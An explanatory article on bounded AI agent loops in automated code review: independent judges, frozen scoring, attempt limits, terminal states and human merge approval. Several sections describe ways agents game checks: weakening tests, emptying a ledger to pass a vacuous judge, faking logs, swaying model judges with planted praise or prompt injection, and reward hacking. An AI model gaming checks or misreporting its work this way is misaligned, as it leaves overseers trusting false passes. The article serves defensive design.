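# Bounded agent loops: judges, fixed targets, attempt limits, stop conditions and human release, with automated code review as the main case

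## What a bounded agent loop is

In a bounded agent loop, an AI agent works on a task, something other than the agent checks the work, and the agent uses the result of the check to try again. The cycle ends when the work meets a target set before the run, or when the run reaches a limit. A person then decides whether to use the result. An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools to open and edit files, run programs and read the output. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, runs the tools, enforces the limits and records what happened.

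The practice developed in software engineering, where checking often takes little effort. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that automated tests can verify code and that an agent can use the test results as feedback for its next try.

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every past version. To propose a change, a developer submits a pull request, which others can read and criticise. It contains a diff, a line-by-line list of what the change adds and removes. The project's test suite is a set of small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. Many projects have a server run the suite on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Once the reviewers approve, someone merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the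 main code.

### An illustrative case

Suppose a company wants its website to let users reset a forgotten password by email. A coding agent writes the change and opens a pull request. A second language model, the AI reviewer, checks the diff against written criteria, scores it from 1 to 5 and lists the problems it found. The target is a score of at least 4 with all tests passing. The agent gets at most five attempts, and the run ends early if two attempts in a row fail to beat the best score so far. Only a person has permission to merge the change.

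| Attempt | Tests | Score | Main finding returned to the agent | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two fail | 2 | the reset link never expires | starts another attempt |
| 2 | all pass | 3 | the same link works twice | starts another attempt |
| 3 | all pass | 3 | the link still works twice if opened in two windows | notes one attempt without progress, continues |
| 4 | all pass | 4 | one unclear variable name | ends the run and waits for a person |

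The run ends at the fourth attempt because the work met the target, so the fifth attempt goes unused. If the fourth score had been another 3, the run would also have ended there, but as a failure for lack of progress. The measure is coarse, since the score did not change when the agent closed part of the hole on the third attempt.

After the fourth attempt the pull request is still only a proposal. The person can merge it, send it back or close it.

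### The six elements

The judge is whatever decides whether an attempt meets the target. The password case has two judges. The test suite is a deterministic check, which gives the same verdict on the same input, while the AI reviewer is a model judge, which may score the same diff differently on a second reading. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes the separation of judge and worker part of its formal definition. It defines a bounded loop as a triple (W, G, B), where W is a worker, G is a gate that the worker cannot write to, and B is a budget of finite ceilings declared in advance. The procedure runs the worker, then the gate, and repeats until the gate passes the work or the budget runs out. The worker may announce that it has finished, but the announcement has no effect on the procedure.

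A target consists of a measure and a threshold, both set before the run. For example, a run can end when the code scores at least 4 out of 5 and passes all tests. The instruction "Improve the password code" sets no threshold, so no judge could determine when to stop.

An attempt is one pass of the worker followed by one verdict from the judge. Feedback is the information the worker receives about a failed attempt before it tries again. In the password case, this is the score, the failing tests and the reviewer's findings. Without feedback, a second attempt would be little more than another sample from the same model on the same task.

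The attempt limit caps the number of such passes. It is the crudest element, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the worker or the judge. A rule that stops the loop for lack of progress depends on its definition of progress. If the harness compared each score only with the one before, scores alternating between 2 and 3 would never produce two bad attempts in a row, and only the limit of five would end the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues use both a maximum number of attempts and a no-progress window in their proofs.

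Stop conditions are the rules that can end a run, including the attempt limit. A run can end because the work met the target, the attempts ran out, progress stalled, something broke, or a person ordered a halt. Each ending should have its own named terminal state, because if a harness reports only "finished", its users can't tell whether the work met the target or the attempts ran out. Bhardwaj and colleagues define five terminal states, of which only "done" is a claim about the work.

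A person makes the release decision outside the loop. In the password case, they decide whether to merge; elsewhere, they might decide whether to publish a document or send a payment. This decision is kept separate because a target never captures everything the person cares about. Anthropic says that tests help verify that a code change works, but people still have to judge whether it fits the wider system. Addy Osmani, whose June 2026 post *Loop Engineering* gave the practice its popular name, writes that even with a separate checker, "done" is a claim and not a proof.

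Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, divides the loop differently, into a trigger that starts it, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory that persists between turns. The trigger and memory matter a great deal in practice, but a loop can be bounded without them. The password loop, for example, would have the same limits whether it was started by hand by a developer or automatically by a new bug report.

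### Other things called loops

The word "loop" is confusing because it has at least three meanings. Macedo distinguishes the ordinary programming loop, an agent's internal cycle, and the external specification that a person writes and hands to a harness. A bounded loop is the third kind.

An ordinary programming loop repeats steps that the programmer has fully written out, such as "for each of these hundred invoices, add the tax". In an agent loop, a model chooses what to do in the repeated step as it goes, and the step may fail in ways the loop's author did not foresee. A harness may still use an ordinary loop to count from attempt one to attempt five.

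The agent's internal cycle is easier to confuse with a bounded loop. Given a task, an agent reasons, calls a tool, observes the result, updates its state and reasons again. In the password case, the agent might open a dozen files, edit three and run the tests four times before handing over its second version, all within one attempt. The cycle normally ends when the model gives a final answer, so the model's own output determines when the work counts as complete. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how an agent can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely if no effective bound covers the cycle. Common frameworks therefore cap it. LangChain limits the number of iterations, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error when a run exceeds its allowed turns. Such a cap limits the cost of a runaway agent, but it does not check the work of an agent that stops early and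 wrongly reports success.

The line between the internal cycle and the external loop is not perfectly clear. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) places it at the session. An agent that runs tests and revises its change within one session is in its internal cycle, while a loop starts new sessions, for instance whenever a build fails. But some products now put an outside check inside a single session. With the goal command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate evaluator model checks the user's condition each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if the condition does not hold. If the user also caps the number of turns, this setup has a judge, a target and a limit, and it seems more useful to count it as a bounded loop than to exclude it because no new session began.

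Many people also call a scheduled prompt a loop. A program that asks an agent every morning to summarise yesterday's messages repeats for ever, but Tuesday's summary has no effect on what the agent does on Wednesday. Macedo's rule is that a loop is justified only when the result of one turn changes the next action; otherwise the task is a one-off on a timer.

Vendors use the word "loop" more loosely. *Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic's Claude Code team, defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met. It lists the morning summary under "time-based loops", along with a prompt that checks a pull request every five minutes, addresses review comments and repairs failed CI runs. The pull request prompt does have feedback, since a failed run changes what the agent does next. But as given, it has no attempt limit and continues until the work is complete or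 the user cancels it.

This looseness affects how to read counts of adoption. Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source repositories in August 2026 and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217 of them, or 0.59%. In 180 of these, events in the repository triggered the loop, mostly for automatic reviews of pull requests. To qualify, an agent had to run without a person starting it each time. A reviewer that comments once on every new pull request can meet that test even if no agent ever acts on the comments. It is unknown how many of the 217 have bounded loops in the stricter sense, so the figure is best read as a count of repositories with unattended agents.

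### How the practice arose

Governing a system by repeated measurement and correction is a much older idea than language models. Macedo traces its present form to autonomic computing, a programme for computer systems that manage themselves, which Kephart and Chess set out in 2003. Their control cycle had four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that drew on a shared store of knowledge. It was meant to let engineers design the controller separately from the parts it controlled, and a bounded loop keeps that separation between harness and worker.

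A language-model pattern close to the password case appeared in December 2024. In Anthropic's sample code *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), one model call generated a response and another evaluated it and returned feedback, in a loop. Anthropic recommended the pattern where the evaluation criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the response. Simon Willison's *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the Anthropic guide of that name, singled out the sample as particularly fun. It paired a prompt that writes code with a prompt that reviews it, and ran the two until the evaluator accepted the code. This loop has a worker, a model judge and feedback, but Willison's description mentions no limit on attempts.

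The technique that made loops popular had even fewer brakes. In July 2025 Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published a single line for the Unix command shell, named after a character in *The Simpsons*:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line feeds the same file of instructions to Claude Code, waits for it to finish, and repeats. The colon is a condition that is always true, so the loop has no exit. Each round begins with an empty context (the text a model can take into account at once), and progress survives only in the files. Huntley wanted tests, type checkers, security scanners and anything else that could reject bad code, and he called these checks backpressure. But his prompt also told the agent to commit and push its changes to the remote repository when the tests passed, so nobody had to approve them first. The human's job was to watch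 the output, adjust the prompt and sometimes throw the work away. He warned readers that they would sometimes wake up to code that did not compile. According to Dex (2026) in *A Brief History of Ralph*, the technique went viral in the last weeks of 2025.

Vendors then built the missing parts into their products. According to Lulla and colleagues, Claude Code gained a command for recurring prompts in March 2026, OpenAI's Codex introduced goals with machine-checkable completion conditions in April, and Claude Code added its own goal command in May. In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line request gives the agent a measure, a threshold and an attempt limit. The agent must bring a web page's score on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, to at least 90, and must stop after five tries.

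The name came last, in June 2026. In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted Claude and that his job was to write loops. Five days later, Peter Steinberger, author of the agent OpenClaw, told developers that they should be designing loops that prompt their agents, and Osmani published his post on "loop engineering" the same day. Steinberger's message had more than eight million views by mid-July.

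Many engineers were skeptical of loops. The best-known objection collected by Lulla and colleagues is that a loop is "a renamed cron job", cron being a Unix program that runs tasks on a schedule. The journalist Gergely Orosz gathered about 210 replies from practitioners and concluded that most of their concrete examples were scheduled or event-triggered jobs with a more capable worker inside. The objection is fair for much of what people call loops, but it is weaker for a loop with a judge and a feedback path, because a schedule has neither. Lulla and colleagues also found that the guides agree closely on what a good loop contains, but several of them build on Osmani's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. None of the guides offered systematic evidence that loops deliver the claimed benefits.

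### Fifty published loops

Macedo studied how people design loops by reading all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and coding each by hand for its trigger, main form of verification, terminal states and several other features.

Half of the loops rely mainly on a deterministic check and another fifth on a rule, such as a required file format, for a total of 70%. Eleven loops (22%) rely mainly on a model judge. Of the remaining four, three wait for a result from the field, such as the outcome of a deployment, and one depends on a person. The password case is closer to the loops that rely on a model judge because its target includes a model's score, although its test suite also provides a deterministic check.

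Named terminal states appear in 74% of the entries. Starting a loop is far less automated than checking one. A person starts 78% of the loops by hand, a schedule starts 12%, and an event starts 10%. Events dominated in the repository study, but that study excluded workflows that a person had to start each time, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

Human approval is part of 36% of the loops, mostly for actions that are destructive, touch a live system, involve money or reach outside parties. This percentage doesn't reliably show how often a person controls release, because an approval can come mid-run, before a risky step, and somebody may review a loop's output even if its entry doesn't mention approval.

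Macedo acknowledges several limits of the study, which is a preprint. One person did the coding, and another might have classed some loops differently. That person had to infer how to class ambiguous entries from their text. The catalogue is a single public collection, not a random sample of loops in use. Lulla and colleagues add that a catalogue can show how people compose loop designs but not how many projects run them. Macedo also did not run any of the fifty loops. A loop counts as deterministically verified if its description includes a deterministic check, but whether that check catches bad work is untested.

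## The judge that checks each attempt

A bounded loop succeeds when its judge passes the work, so a pass is only as reliable as the judge. Most of the fifty loops that Macedo studied rely on deterministic checks or rules, but it is easy to write a deterministic check that passes bad work. How much to trust a pass depends on whether the worker could have influenced it and how often the judge errs when nobody interferes.

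### Independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a judge independent when it is a separate object from the worker, it does not read the worker's transcript (the record of what the worker did and wrote), and its code is in files the worker cannot write to.

To enforce the last condition, the loop's author lists the protected files before any run. The list covers the judge's code, its reference data and the settings that determine which tests run. The worker may change anything else in the workspace. After each turn, the harness scans the workspace again. If the worker has changed or deleted a protected file, or added a new one that matches the list, the run ends before the judge starts. The test settings need protection because the worker could pass without editing any tests by changing which ones the runner collects.

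Many teams keep a validation step in the same repository as the work it validates, which doesn't make it independent by this definition. The step is a separate piece of code, so it meets the first condition. But an agent that can edit the work can also edit the check, even in the same commit (a saved set of changes), and nothing in the run prevents it. The step often also receives the agent's transcript or a summary of it, so the agent can sway the verdict by describing its work persuasively.

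The password loop has the same weakness by default. Its tests sit in the repository that the agent edits, so an agent that can't make the expiry test pass could weaken the test instead. The harness could reject any attempt that changes an existing test and let the agent add new tests in a folder that doesn't count towards the target. The AI reviewer needs the diff and the original task, but not the agent's description of the pull request.

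The goal command in Claude Code also falls short of the definition. According to Macedo, its evaluator model checks the stopping condition against what the agent has shown in the transcript. The transcript may contain real test output, which is good evidence, but it also contains the agent's commentary. Other products have no outside judge. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an agent harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026. According to its documentation, the worker itself declares the task complete, and an independent evaluator is left for later.

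Independence in this sense concerns only who can read and write what, so the worker and the judge may still make the same mistakes. If one model writes the tests and later the password code, it may overlook the link that works twice both times. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own related experiments, in which one instance of a model handed work to another instance of the same model. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but changing only the vendor did not. These were pairs of workers, so the 90% figure can't be applied to a worker and its judge, but it is a reason to worry about shared blind spots.

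### The verification ladder

Macedo ranks judges on a ladder of five levels, from the most rigorous to the least.

| Level | Judge | Example | What the loop loses compared with the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic check | a program's exit code, or output compared with a stored correct answer | – |
| 2 | Rule | a required file format, or a linter (a program that flags suspect code) | evidence that the work does its job, since a rule mostly covers form |
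| 3 | Delayed field result | a deployment, or a customer's response | speed, since the result may arrive long after the attempt |
| 4 | Model judge | a second model that scores against written criteria | a tie to fact, since the score is an opinion |
| 5 | Human | a person who approves the work | automation, since the loop has to wait |

The levels overlap more than the table suggests. Macedo lists tests under delayed field results, but a test suite returns an exit code, and exit codes belong at the top. It seems sensible to put a quick, repeatable suite at level 1 and a slow trial on a live system at level 3. Under that split, the password loop combines a level 1 judge with a level 4 judge.

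Macedo's main advice is "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1". A harness that reports "target met" for the password code is partly reporting a model's opinion, and whoever decides on the merge should know that. If a loop must use a model judge, Macedo wants it to be a different model from the one that did the work. Of the fifty loops in the catalogue, eleven rely mainly on a model judge, and most of those separate the worker from the checker or add a critic. Only 18% of all fifty loops separate the two roles.

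The ladder ranks rigour, not relevance. A person may notice that the reset email is confusing, which an exit code can't show. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue, however, that many requirements that seem to need judgement can be turned into deterministic checks. In their catalogue, an objective counts as measurable if it has a numeric target, a unit and a deadline in a fixed date format, and prose counts as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words. They initially labelled four requirements as impossible to check mechanically, but later wrote a check for each.

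They argue that judgement belongs in writing the rule, where anyone can inspect it, because a model that judges afresh on every attempt leaves no such record. This is persuasive for the measurable objective. It is weaker for readability, since they admit that their sentence-length check is only a proxy, and short sentences can be unreadable too. A team that replaces a model judge with a rule gets repeatable verdicts, but the rule may answer a narrower question than the one the team cared about.

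### Why two verdicts are too few

Suppose a loop asks an agent to produce a file in JSON, a text format for structured data. The judge compares it with its own reference file, also in JSON, but fails partway through because one of the two files is unreadable.

If the judge can't read the agent's file, the work is bad, and the agent should be told and try again. If the judge can't read the reference file, the run should stop and report a broken judge, because the agent isn't allowed to change that file and more attempts won't help. The garbled bytes could be the same in both cases. A judge that can only pass or fail the work gives the harness no way to tell the cases apart, so the harness will either waste attempts on a fault the agent can't repair or abandon a run the agent could have saved.

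Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. After examining the work, the judge returns pass if the condition holds and reject if it does not. The third verdict, incapacity, means that the judge could not form an opinion, and they allow it only when someone called the judge incorrectly or a protected file is missing or unreadable. The list of protected files already records who is responsible for each file, so the harness doesn't have to guess after a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that exactly one verdict applies to every case if the judge finishes running and follows the rule.

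An empty or garbled file from the worker never counts as incapacity under this rule, because the lack of anything to check is a fact about the work.

Before they adopted the rule, 24 of their checks reported incapacity when the worker's file was empty or malformed. Each of these reports ended a run when a short error message might have let the worker fix the problem. The mistake also distorted their measurements. In one experiment, 84 of 233 test cases received no verdict and were left out of the count, and the error rate on the rest looked perfect.

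### Checks that pass anything

A judge can be independent and deterministic and still pass worthless work. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens.

A judge is vacuous if its check passes when the worker's files are missing or empty. A worker can then delete everything and reach "done" on its first attempt.

In one of their loops, an agent had to repair a set of accounts that did not balance. The judge required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. The easiest way to pass was to delete every transaction, because an empty ledger has zero debits, zero credits and nothing to categorize. The prompt prohibited deleting rows, but nothing checked whether the agent had done so.

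The same thing can happen when the work is complete. Another loop was meant to catch invented legal citations, after courts had penalised lawyers for filing them. Its judge searched the document for citations using the abbreviations in a reference file of known law reports, then checked each one it found. In a test, it passed a document containing the invented case *Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100*, because "F.3d" was not in the reference file and the search found no citation. An invented case is especially likely to name a law report that the file does not contain, so the check was weakest for the citations it was meant to catch.

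Reviewers easily miss vacuity because each line of the check is correct. Debits should equal credits, but a statement about every item in a collection is true when the collection is empty, so the check passes even when it has no entries to compare.

The remedy is to require that the work exists before checking anything else. The accounting judge now has a list of the original transactions and rejects the work if any are missing. Deciding how much to require takes some judgement too, because a judge with overly strict requirements will reject sound work.

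Self-attestation means the party under examination supplies the value that the judge checks. Suppose the password loop checked link expiry by reading a log that the agent's own code writes. The agent could write "link expired" to the log without making any link expire. Requiring the log to exist would not help, because a false log would also meet that requirement. The judge has to obtain the value independently of the agent, for example by requesting a link, waiting and trying to use it.

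The three cases Bhardwaj and colleagues found were in the code around their judges. In one, the harness required a written reason for every pass. It checked whether the reason was blank by calling the reason's own function, so a specially built blank reason could pass the check. In another, a test of their installer used a stand-in for the user's system that accepted an installation many real systems refuse, so the test passed while the installer failed for users.

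Two commercial coding agents found these three cases when they audited the code, and the researchers reproduced each one by hand. The cases show that the defect exists, but not how common it is.

### Measuring a judge with seeded defects

Bhardwaj and colleagues used mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s, to measure how often their judges were wrong. The tester deliberately makes altered copies of sound work, called mutants, and records whether the check detects the changes. The false accept rate is the share of defective mutants that the judge passes. The false reject rate is the share of sound mutants, those with only harmless changes, that it rejects. Both rates matter because a judge that rejects everything has a false accept rate of zero.

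They drew the work from a catalogue of 69 loops that ships with their software and covers legal, financial, clinical and software tasks, among others. Someone who writes both a check and the defects used to test it tends to think of the same problems for both. To reduce this risk, they generated most of the mutants with a program and added an automatic test to check that the program never consulted a judge. The type of edit determined whether a mutant counted as defective, before any judge saw it.

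Five coding agents also wrote 38 defects by hand. The agents saw the purpose of each loop and a finished piece of work, but not the check. Their defects were subtler. One kept a required heading in a contract but reversed the obligation beneath it. Another split a password into two pieces of text so that a scan for secrets would miss it. A third was a software test that contained no assertions.

The work exposed 47 defects in judges that had already passed review and shipped. The paper describes all 47 as vacuity, but its breakdown doesn't quite support that. In 34 cases the judge accepted defective work, including 14 where a partial fix had not been enough. In two cases the judge rejected sound work, and in eleven it reported that it was unable to judge when it should have rejected the work.

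They then repaired the judges and ran the mutants again. This time the judges passed none of 209 defective mutants and rejected none of 62 sound ones. Taken at face value, this puts the false accept rate below about 1.8%, with 95% confidence.

Because the same mutants had shown them what to repair, the score of zero mostly confirmed that the repairs had worked on those mutants. They call this saturation. The program that made the mutants also produced only a few kinds of defect. It emptied a file, filled it with blank space or replaced it with filler text. Each destroys the whole piece of work, so a judge can catch them all just by noticing that the work is gone.

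For a fairer test, they left the repaired judges unchanged and made a new family of mutants that kept the structure of the work but removed its content. These included documents with headings and no text, data files with every field present but blank, and programs whose functions did nothing. The judges passed 21 of 67 mutants, but when they examined all 21, they found that seven were not defects. For example, one loop required that no test contain a fixed pause, and the emptied tests met that requirement. Excluding those seven, the judges passed 14 of 60, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%.

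Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. They had found that a judge of runbooks (instructions for operating a system) passed a document with all seven required headings and nothing under them, and they fixed that judge. Their judges of privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data processing agreements had the same flaw, but nobody fixed those, so a data processing agreement with empty clauses still passed.

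The 23.3% is not a general error rate for judges either, because Bhardwaj and colleagues aimed the new mutants at a gap that the old ones could not reach. They tested only their own checks, so another team's judges might do better or worse. They also wrote the loops, the judges and the mutant program, and settled the disputed cases. The method is more useful than the number if a team keeps inventing new kinds of defect, because more mutants of the old kind will only confirm that earlier repairs work.

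False rejects may need this kind of testing even more. Six faulty checks were found by hand before the experiment. The problem was documented for three of the four that accepted bad work, but for neither of the two that rejected sound work. Six cases are very few, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who writes a check thinks about what it might miss and is less likely to imagine the sound work it might reject.

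### Model judges on code

Bhardwaj and colleagues excluded models from that catalogue of judges because the error rate would then depend on which model they used that day. But many review loops, including the password loop, depend on a model.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of error. They took more than 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks and paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models then judged whether each solution met the written requirement, without running any tests. In the simplest version, the models only answered yes or no, while in the fullest they also had to explain each rejection and write a fix. The table gives the results for three of the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions.

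| Model | False accepts, yes or no only | False accepts, with explanation and fix | False rejects, yes or no only | False rejects, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0% | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

Asking for more detail made these models stricter and increased their total errors. In a second benchmark, the prompt that asked for the most detail raised GPT-4o's rejections of correct code from 184 to 451, while its false accepts fell from 19 to almost none. This is a problem for a repair loop, because the worker needs the reviewer to explain what is wrong.

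Jin and Chen also looked at the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48.2% were claims of faulty logic, often without an example to show the fault. Another 14.1% were claims that the code broke a requirement that wasn't in the task. In a loop, each mistaken rejection uses up an attempt, and the worker may damage correct code while trying to satisfy the reviewer.

Some models were too lenient on other tasks. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter open model, accepted 40% of the buggy programs in the QuixBugs benchmark when it answered only yes or no.

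These rates may not carry over to a current review loop. The tasks were short, self-contained functions, whereas a pull request reviewer has to understand how a change fits into a large project. The models were also older than the best ones available in autumn 2026. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but assuming so without measuring would be unwise.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) gives some idea of why model judges err. In 37% of the false accepts, the model missed wrong behaviour, such as the absence of a check for empty values that the task explicitly requested. In 19% of the false rejects, it misinterpreted what the code did. A few apparent false rejects were correct because the code had a fault that the tests missed, and a deterministic check such as a test can repeat the same error on every run.

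Model judges also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) showed judges one good and one bad piece of code and asked which was better. They then left the code unchanged but added a short note to the prompt, such as a claim that one candidate followed an expert handbook or was a refined version. They showed each pair in both orders, so the note sometimes favoured the good code and sometimes the bad.

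The notes often improved accuracy when they favoured the good code and greatly reduced it when they favoured the bad. The largest drop for a judge based on an OpenAI GPT model came when it chose between sets of software tests, a task where random guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% after a note praised one candidate's formatting and trivia.

A judge in a repair loop usually scores one attempt on its own, so the effect might be larger or smaller there. But a coding agent can easily produce the same sort of note. It may write in the pull request that the code follows standard guidance, without intending to mislead. This is a practical reason to withhold the agent's account from the judge, though withholding it is only a partial defence because the agent can make the same claims in code comments.

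Zhao and colleagues also found that a small general-purpose model gave its verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. The three-verdict rule does not cover this case well, since nobody called the judge incorrectly and no protected file is missing. It is probably safest to treat an unusable answer as incapacity, and such an answer should certainly never count as a pass.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own work or that of a closely related model. There is less evidence of it in judging code. One of the notes in the same experiment told the judge that its own model family had written a candidate. That can show whether a judge favours code labelled as its family's work, but not whether it recognises and favours its own style without a label.

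In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, every model judge underrated the correctness of human-written code by a large margin. The cause could be a preference for machine-written code or the general strictness that Jin and Chen observed. Using a different model as the judge still seems sensible, since it may also reduce shared blind spots. Macedo warns that a worker and judge with the same context are prone to gaming the score.

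Results are much better when the question is narrow and the judge has the evidence it needs. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether reported security flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security labelled a random sample of 50 reports without seeing the model's verdicts, and the model agreed with them on 48. In the other two, it had rejected a real match. The researchers then checked every match the model had accepted across the whole evaluation and found one error. But this judge could consult the known answer, which the reviewer of a new pull request doesn't have.

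*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the verdicts of three models with the majority label from three people on 200 cases of coding agents at work. The models agreed well with people on specific checks, such as whether an agent had left its environment intact. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking its actions through a long log. This suggests that "can someone use the same link twice?" is a better question for the reviewer in the password loop than "is this change good?"

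### Requiring a deterministic check as well

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a simple result about combining a model judge with a deterministic check. If work passes only when both judges pass it, then adding the model cannot raise the false accept rate on any single attempt. Write α for the false accept rate and β for the false reject rate:

α(both) ≤ α(deterministic check alone)

β(both) ≥ β(deterministic check alone)

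Suppose that the password loop's tests wrongly pass 20 of every 100 defective changes. The AI reviewer may catch some of those 20, and it cannot reverse the tests' rejection of the other 80, so at most 20 pass both checks. For sound changes, the reviewer can only add rejections. If the tests reject 3 of every 100 sound changes and the reviewer rejects 26, together they reject between 26 and 29.

The proof assumes nothing about the model's accuracy, but it does require both judges to pass the work. If a pass from either judge were enough, a careless reviewer could approve work that the tests had rejected. Averaging the two verdicts could have the same effect. The harness does not allow any rule for combining judges except requiring both to pass.

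They also point out that the tests ignore text planted to manipulate a model, which is known as prompt injection. They conclude that injection gains an attacker nothing, which is true only in comparison with a loop that has no reviewer. On its second attempt, the password code passed every test while the same link still worked twice, and only the reviewer caught the flaw. An attacker who fooled the reviewer would have gotten the flawed code accepted. The tests limit the overall rate of false accepts, but they can't catch a flaw they don't cover.

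The guarantee also applies to one attempt at a time. A loop lets the worker resubmit to the same judge, so the chance that a defect gets through grows with the number of attempts.

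## The target and why its scoring must stay fixed

A target needs a measure, a threshold and a rule that neither changes during a run, because the loop acts on comparisons between scores. If the harness in the password loop had lowered the required score from 4 to 3 after the first attempt, the run would have ended at the second attempt and reported success, even though the reset link still worked twice. A change in the measure does similar damage and is harder to notice. If a more lenient reviewer had taken over before the fourth attempt, the rise from 3 to 4 might have come from the new reviewer rather than from better code.

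### What to freeze

Scores from different attempts are comparable only if the harness holds these things constant:

- the rubric, meaning the written criteria and the description of each score
- the judge model, down to its exact version
- the whole prompt around the rubric, including the output format and the sampling settings
- the test files and everything they read
- the base version of the code, which is the commit the agent's change starts from

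A small change in a prompt's wording can change what a score means. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives an example in which two prompts ask the same model for a score from 0 to 4, but the second also tells it to reserve 4 for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. Even when rewording kept the meaning, it moved about 30% of scores by one point in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025). The judges' agreement with human scores stayed mostly the same, but in a loop, one point can decide whether the work passes or needs another attempt.

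Replacing the judge model can change scoring more, and the direction is hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of several models score the same research proposals with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. With a pass mark of 6, the two versions disagreed on 32.7% of 220 proposals, although part of that disagreement was the ordinary noise of scoring the same work twice. A newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. A newer Mistral model gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, yet it could still tell clean code from buggy code on 48 code review items.

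A team can't always keep using the model version it chose. During the essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider cut off the researchers' access to one of the models. If that happens mid-run, the harness should end the run rather than continue with a substitute.

A frozen judge can still give different verdicts on the same input. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asked a fixed version of GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. An attempt can therefore pass by luck, which is one reason to limit attempts.

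For tests, the list of protected files already keeps most of the scoring fixed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) names some items that belong on the list, such as sample data and stored expected outputs.

It is easy to forget to keep the base version fixed. If a colleague merges a change to the email code between the second and third attempts, a test may start failing for reasons unrelated to the agent. Running every attempt against one recorded commit avoids this. Somebody then has to rerun the tests against the current main code before merging, because it may have changed since that commit.

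The people responsible for the loop may revise any of these items between runs, but the worker may not, and the harness may not do so on its own initiative. Scores from before and after a revision are not directly comparable.

Zhang and Yang suggest that before a team changes judges, it should have the old and new judges score the same small, fixed set of items, some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. For the password team, these could be a few dozen old pull requests.

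- If the new judge gives most items the same score, or can't separate sound from flawed, the team shouldn't use it.
- If it ranks the items differently, beyond the usual noise, the team should rescore earlier work or keep the old judge.
- If it is only stricter or more lenient across the board, the team can adjust for the difference.

They found that about 24 well-chosen items were enough when the judge was working properly. But a small set can understate a change. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on only 12.5% of the 48 trial items, compared with 32.7% of the larger pool.

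### Four targets, from easy to impossible

A numeric target is the simplest kind, but it still needs a procedure for measuring the number. Anthropic gives the example of a Lighthouse score of at least 90. That score depends on which page the tool loads and which device and connection it simulates. It also varies between runs, so the loop's author should decide beforehand whether to use a single run or the median of several.

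A target such as a reviewer score of at least 4 out of 5 sets an exact threshold on a vague measure. The rubric can make the measure more precise by describing each score, for example by reserving 4 and 5 for changes with no security flaw and no missing requirement. Without these descriptions, the difference between a 3 and a 4 depends on how the model interprets "good", which can vary between runs.

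"No blocking findings" is a threshold of zero on a count that the reviewer controls. If the rubric doesn't define "blocking", the reviewer can treat the double use of the link as blocking on one attempt and as minor on the next. A reviewer that crashes halfway through the diff also reports no findings, so the harness has to require a completed review, for the same reason that the accounting judge had to require the original transactions.

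"Clean code" has no measure. Macedo argues that nobody can run a loop on a goal of pure judgement, such as writing a Nobel-worthy novel, because there is no reproducible check for when to stop. A team can substitute things it can check, such as no linter warnings, no duplicated blocks and no function longer than fifty lines, but the agent may meet all of them with code that is still very hard to read. The target is then accurately described as "meets these three rules", and a person decides at release whether the code is clean.

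### How the score comes apart from quality

An attempt's score depends on both the quality of the work and the judge's mistakes about it. A loop that optimises for a higher score therefore rewards mistakes in the work's favour as well as real improvements. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality does not improve.

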